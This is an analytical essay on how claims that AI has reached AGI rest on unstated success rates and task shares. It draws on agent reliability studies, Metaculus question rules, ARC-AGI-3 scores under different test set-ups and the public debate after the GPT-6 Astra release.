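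Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. They also tested each agent with reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tools made to fail with a probability of 20%.

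Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months covered, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Many did worse when the request was simply reworded, though they handled broken tools well. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would get wrong, and some of the latest were worse.

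Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the metrics work. Suppose last year's agent always solved four tasks out of ten and always failed the other six. This year's agent still always solves the four and solves each of the other six half the time. Its accuracy has risen from 40% to 70%, but its outcome consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.4. Nobody would lose by switching to the new agent, since users who handed the six tasks to a person can still do so. Rabanser and colleagues observe that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem. Smaller models may also be consistent because they more often fail a task every time. The study mentions consistent failure as a likely reason why some models score higher on harder tasks.

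Robustness had little room to improve because most models already scored close to the maximum of 1 on τ-bench for coping with faults and format changes, which make up two thirds of the robustness score. Each task was also run only five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 for outcome consistency, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average because chance makes the results on some tasks lopsided.

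Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits, including only two benchmarks, a single agent setup for each, and an AI judge for safety. They also thank four readers who found a mistake in an earlier version's outcome-consistency calculation. These problems don't undermine the finding that agents often fail at tasks they have just solved, which rests on simple counts of repeated runs, but they make the flat overall trend weaker evidence than it appears in the graph. The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, which came later, was fully consistent in one category of DMAIC-Bench, so consistency seems attainable on some kinds of work.

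Rabanser and colleagues reject the more basic objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway and needs no separate measure. They answer that this is true only when accuracy reaches 100%, and that developers keep making harder benchmarks as models improve. They accept that consistency can be undesirable, as when a brainstorming tool keeps giving the same ideas, and let users leave out any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. That flexibility is sensible, but it means that "reliable" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which metrics count and what score each requires.

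They recommend that requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. They write that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". By the conversion formula, Opus 4.6 would reach 90% only on tasks of up to about 18 minutes.

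## How readers have filled the gaps with different assumptions

Most people who say that a system has or hasn't reached AGI don't state how often it has to succeed, but their examples, tests and objections each depend on some assumption about this. Readers have made at least five different assumptions, which account for much of the argument that followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

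### Five assumptions about how often is enough

The most lenient assumption is that a system needs to succeed only once. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has asked since 2020 when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. According to the copy of the rules on Longterm Wiki, a single well-designed demonstration is enough.

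Other readers assume that succeeding in half the attempts is enough. METR has used a 50% success rate for its time horizons since 2025. It doesn't present that rate as a pass mark, but the November 2026 headline that AI "can now" finish a week's work in effect treated it as one.

A third group compares the system with an average person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* does this for a 2026 test made up of small computer games without instructions. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and it compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the median for the people who finished that level.

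Some set a fixed high mark. The same Metaculus question that accepts one good Turing test also requires 90% accuracy on two written tests.

The last assumption is that the system must not fail where a competent person wouldn't. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, made an extreme version of this assumption in September 2026. He told the Australian magazine Information Age, for its article *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that he was sure someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra couldn't. Legg's minimal AGI is a more careful version of this assumption.

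Suppose an agent reads dates from a calendar correctly 92% of the time, while the median adult manages 98%. The agent also detects forged signatures 70% of the time, while the median adult manages 60%.

| Assumption | Calendar | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One success | Pass | Pass |
| Half the attempts | Pass | Pass |
| The median adult's rate | Fail | Pass |
| A fixed 90% | Pass | Fail |
| No failure that a competent person wouldn't make | Fail | Probably pass |

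On one task the agent meets the human standard but misses the fixed mark, and on the other it does the reverse, so neither standard is always stricter. The last row is uncertain because the result also depends on the kind of failures. People would be surprised if the agent accepted a signature with the wrong name in it, however good its average was.

### What changes in retelling

Some assumptions enter when one writer summarises another. Under Google DeepMind's levels, a general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks and must also reach a given percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. Todd's essay *Do we already have AGI?*, which predates Astra, condenses this to the 50th percentile of skilled humans "at a wide range of non-physical tasks". Everything in that summary has a basis in the original, but it leaves out "most". A system that reached the median on 40 very different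 tasks out of 100 would cover a wide range of tasks but not most of them.

Todd also reserves the label "AGI" for systems at the Competent level or above, although ChatGPT was already an "Emerging AGI" on DeepMind's scale in 2023. He argues that AI hasn't reached AGI, partly because it is still worse than almost all humans at tasks like organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. But under his own summary, a system can be bad at several tasks and still cover a wide range, so such failures don't rule out AGI. He seems to require a share of tasks closer to "nearly all", the wording of a definition by Geoffrey Hinton that he also quotes.

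Todd also makes the definition in OpenAI's charter stricter. The charter's definition requires systems that outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work, which Todd explains as preferring to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. If AI were the better hire for 60% of jobs, and those jobs produced 60% of the economy's value, it would meet an ordinary reading of the charter but not Todd's version.

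*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) goes further, describing DeepMind's upper levels as "skilled in any task". The paper proposes a nearer goal than AGI, a system that beats human experts in at least one task and keeps its general abilities. It uses AGI as a contrast, so "any" may only mean that AGI's skills aren't confined to chosen specialities. But a reader who learned the levels from this paper would probably think the upper ones require skill in 100% of tasks, which Morris and colleagues expressly declined to require.

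The "Minimum Performance Threshold" column in Lassiter and Bent's 2026 survey is a five-step hierarchy of agent skills without percentiles. Readers could mistake it for a version of DeepMind's levels, which also have five steps, but it would be unfair to call it a distortion of them. The heading could still mislead someone who cites the table second-hand into reporting that an agent had passed a threshold, even though the column gives no number for one.

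Critics' tests also change when other writers describe them. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet as concrete examples of what a well-educated adult can do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Very few adults can write one, and the bet predates the definition that mentions a well-educated adult. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, calls the tasks "10 AGI requirements", though an AI needs to complete only eight of them for Brundage to win.

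### Numbers in forecasting questions

A forecasting site has to be more precise than most essays, because somebody must eventually decide whether the event has happened. When Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters, their median date was April 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038.

The rules of this question combine very different standards of reliability:

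- The system must "reliably pass" the two-hour Turing test, with judges who ask difficult questions, but one demonstration satisfies the condition.
- It must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and again one demonstration is enough.
- On a large collection of exam-style questions, it must get at least 75% right in every subject and average at least 90%.
- It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and only its first answer to each one counts.

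The last condition rules out pass@k because a developer can't submit the best of several answers. The first in effect allows it, since one passed Turing test is enough. If a system passes such a test one time in ten and ten teams each test it once, the chance that at least one team reports a pass is 65%. A system could therefore meet every condition while failing nine Turing tests out of ten, but it could not do so if it solved only 89% of the programming problems.

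This is partly justified, because a two-hour test with expert judges is expensive to repeat, while a computer can grade thousands of programming problems overnight. Metaculus's staff also decide whether a test was well designed, and they could reject a lucky pass against weak judges. But anyone who took "reliably" literally would be forecasting a later event than the one that settles the question.

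Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI. It requires passing a simpler Turing test, scoring 90% on Winograd schemas, reaching the 75th percentile in math on the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and exploring all of an old Atari game after limited practice. According to the wording Matuschak quotes in his notes, a typical college-educated person could easily do everything in the weak version, whereas each task in the general version need only be something that some people can do.

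By February 2026, AI had met three of the four weak conditions, according to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), which relays his count, gives the SAT mark as "75%", which looks like a share of correct answers, although the condition refers to a rank among students. It also credits the three successes to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Metaculus requires one unified system to meet all the conditions, to rule out combinations of specialised programs. GPT-4.5 could probably have met the two conditions credited to the older models, but a strict judge would want to see the results.

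### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Axios reported that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it.

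In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman said that AI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. He didn't say what he thought that threshold was.

In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, defined AGI on a podcast as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. TechSpot reports that on a later earnings call he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg notes that this post didn't mention his March definition. The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre.

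The AGI Society, a research association, responded on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which points out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The paper compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. That month OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was therefore evidence of what OpenAI could build, but not of Astra's ability to make discoveries.

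### 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test

The score both sides quoted most came from ARC-AGI-3. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it measures efficiency. A system gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A system could score 62.7% by failing some levels or by finishing nearly all of them with too many actions, so the score isn't a success rate.

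ARC Prize tested Astra in two main set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's memory features |
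|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights the 99.9% and explains in a footnote that the company's set-up changes two settings to match real use better. OpenAI reports the best score at any effort level, but this affects the result far less than the choice of set-up, since the second column averages 98.3%. Higher spending on computing doesn't explain the higher score either, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

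OpenAI had argued for the second set-up before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize accepts that it is useful to test a model with the features its maker designed for it, and now publishes both scores. But it prefers the standard set-up for comparing companies and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

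A customer who buys Astra with its memory features can reasonably rely on the higher score, while the lower one is fairer for comparing Astra with a rival tested in the same minimal set-up. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates how much the set-up contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 14% in the standard set-up, so tripling its score would give about 40% at most. The rest of the increase to 99.9% must have come mainly from the better model.

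ARC Prize's comparison with people is also stricter than it looks, because the baseline leaves out everyone who didn't finish a level. If 100 people try a level, 60 finish and the AI matches the median finisher, it has done better than about 70 of the 100. In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

Even so, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

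### Thirteen lower scores

OpenAI's announcement contains lower scores for tasks closer to ordinary work. Astra got 41.4% on AutomationBench, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer that gives partial credit. Altogether, OpenAI gives 13 results for computer use, professional work and coding as percentages. If each one stood for one kind of task, the number that Astra "can do" would depend on the pass mark:

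| Required score | Benchmarks on which Astra reaches it |
|---|---|
| 40% | 13 of 13 |
| 50% | 11 of 13 |
| 60% | 7 of 13 |
| 70% | 5 of 13 |
| 90% | 3 of 13 |

Astra does most kinds of task on this list if the pass mark is 60%, but not if it is 70%. This calculation is crude, because two of the 13 tests are versions of the same coding test and nobody chose the set to represent the economy. Benchmark designers also pick hard tasks, so a score of 41% on AutomationBench doesn't mean that Astra fails at most office chores. A fair comparison with people would need their scores on the same tests. Still, a supporter and a critic could easily choose different pass marks and reach opposite conclusions about "most" from the same results.

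Readers also disagree about the number of attempts. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If its chance of success in one attempt were 88% on every task and the attempts were independent, it would solve a given task four times in a row 60% of the time.

OpenAI changed five of the published figures after launch, Fortune found, according to The Next Web. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. If a level definition had set a limit of 3%, Astra would briefly have met it.

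### Marcus and other critics

Gary Marcus replied on the day of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the system impressive and was delighted that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long campaigned for. But he wrote that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, which he considered the key question. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and challenged OpenAI to try Astra on the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

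After Huang's post, Marcus was harsher, saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester quotes this but accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write a definition of AGI and then turned to a harder list. The complaint is fair for the Oscar and Pulitzer tasks, but it doesn't address robustness, which would matter just as much under the definition Marcus helped to write.

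Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave Roytburg a more everyday example. He had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This would count as one success in one attempt if the tester checked only the playlists, but as a failure if the model had to work alone.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI because, she argues, no definition is stable enough to judge it by. In Information Age she asks which humans AGI is supposed to be smarter than, at what, under what conditions and with what tools or memory. Her argument counts equally against a confident "no", so it supports the conclusion that nobody can tell whether Astra has achieved AGI.

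By October the argument focused more on reliability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside evaluators thought inflated laboratory scores and opaque testing made it hard to tell how reliable Astra was.

### The case for saying yes

Forrester's defence is the most explicit, and it benefits from criteria the company published in August 2025, a year before Astra. Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected the first of four stages, "competent" AGI, to work within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester concludes that Astra only just qualifies. It concedes that today's models collaborate unreliably, but says the first stage requires no more than that.

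A low success rate is acceptable under these conditions because a supervisor catches the mistakes. But a system that only has to be effective in one specific domain is hard to call general, and Forrester's own definition includes the phrase "across domains". Some of Forrester's evidence is also weaker than it appears. Forrester credits Astra with writing its own software libraries in the run that scored 62.7%, but ARC Prize observed those libraries in a third set-up, which let the model run code.

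Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a better argument for generality. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. By this standard, AGI arrived years before Astra. The view is consistent and doesn't require deciding how many errors are too many. But an employer then can't tell from the term "AGI" whether to rely on the system, which is why Morris and colleagues rejected this view in 2023.

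A stronger defence of Astra would combine his point with the test results. People count as generally intelligent despite their gaps and mistakes. Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, so it can at least attempt most work that people do on a computer. It also learned unfamiliar games without instructions, using fewer actions than the typical person who finished them. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research who thinks Astra lacks a creative spark, told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. That also supports the defence, because few people could match an AI pioneer's work.

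This is a good argument that Astra has breadth and learns quickly, but it doesn't show that Astra does most jobs as reliably as the people who now do them. Axios noted at the launch that this remained to be seen.

### The numbers each position needs

None of these people gave both a task share and a success rate. Every entry in the table is inferred from what they said, except the eight tasks out of ten in Marcus's bet and ARC Prize's "any skill".

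| Position | Task share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman: the AGI era has begun | Almost all intellectual tasks on a computer | About 40%, if the 13 benchmarks are typical tasks |
| Huang: AGI has arrived | Certain tasks, or building one large company | One success |
| Forrester: barely competent AGI | One domain | Whatever a close supervisor can correct |
| Agüera y Arcas: AGI came with language models | An open-ended range | Above zero |
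| Marcus: not shown | Eight tasks out of ten | High enough to hold up outside tests |
| Walsh: very doubtful | Everything that is trivial for an eight-year-old | About the child's own rate |
| ARC Prize: not claimed | Any skill a human can acquire | At least human efficiency in learning |

Brockman's task share comes from an April 2026 interview. According to StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he expected AGI to be "jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. If the 13 benchmarks represent such tasks, a pass mark much above 40% would exclude some of them. He could reply that the benchmarks are far harder than everyday work and that Astra succeeds much more often on ordinary tasks. That may well be true, but he would then need evidence from ordinary tasks rather than a score on unfamiliar games.

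Huang's entry is the least certain because his statements are inconsistent. If the billion-dollar company is still his test, a single such company would presumably satisfy it, even after a thousand failed attempts. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the idea is hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business. If "certain tasks" is the test, Huang is right, but a chess computer would also pass.

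Walsh's position also implicitly requires a reliability figure. Children make mistakes too, so testers would first have to measure how often, as with Legg's minimal AGI. Walsh would then need a task on which the child is clearly more dependable than Astra.

More test results of the same kind are unlikely to lead these people to agree. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, with models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. But Agüera y Arcas did not need a higher score, and Marcus had asked for evidence from a different kind of task.
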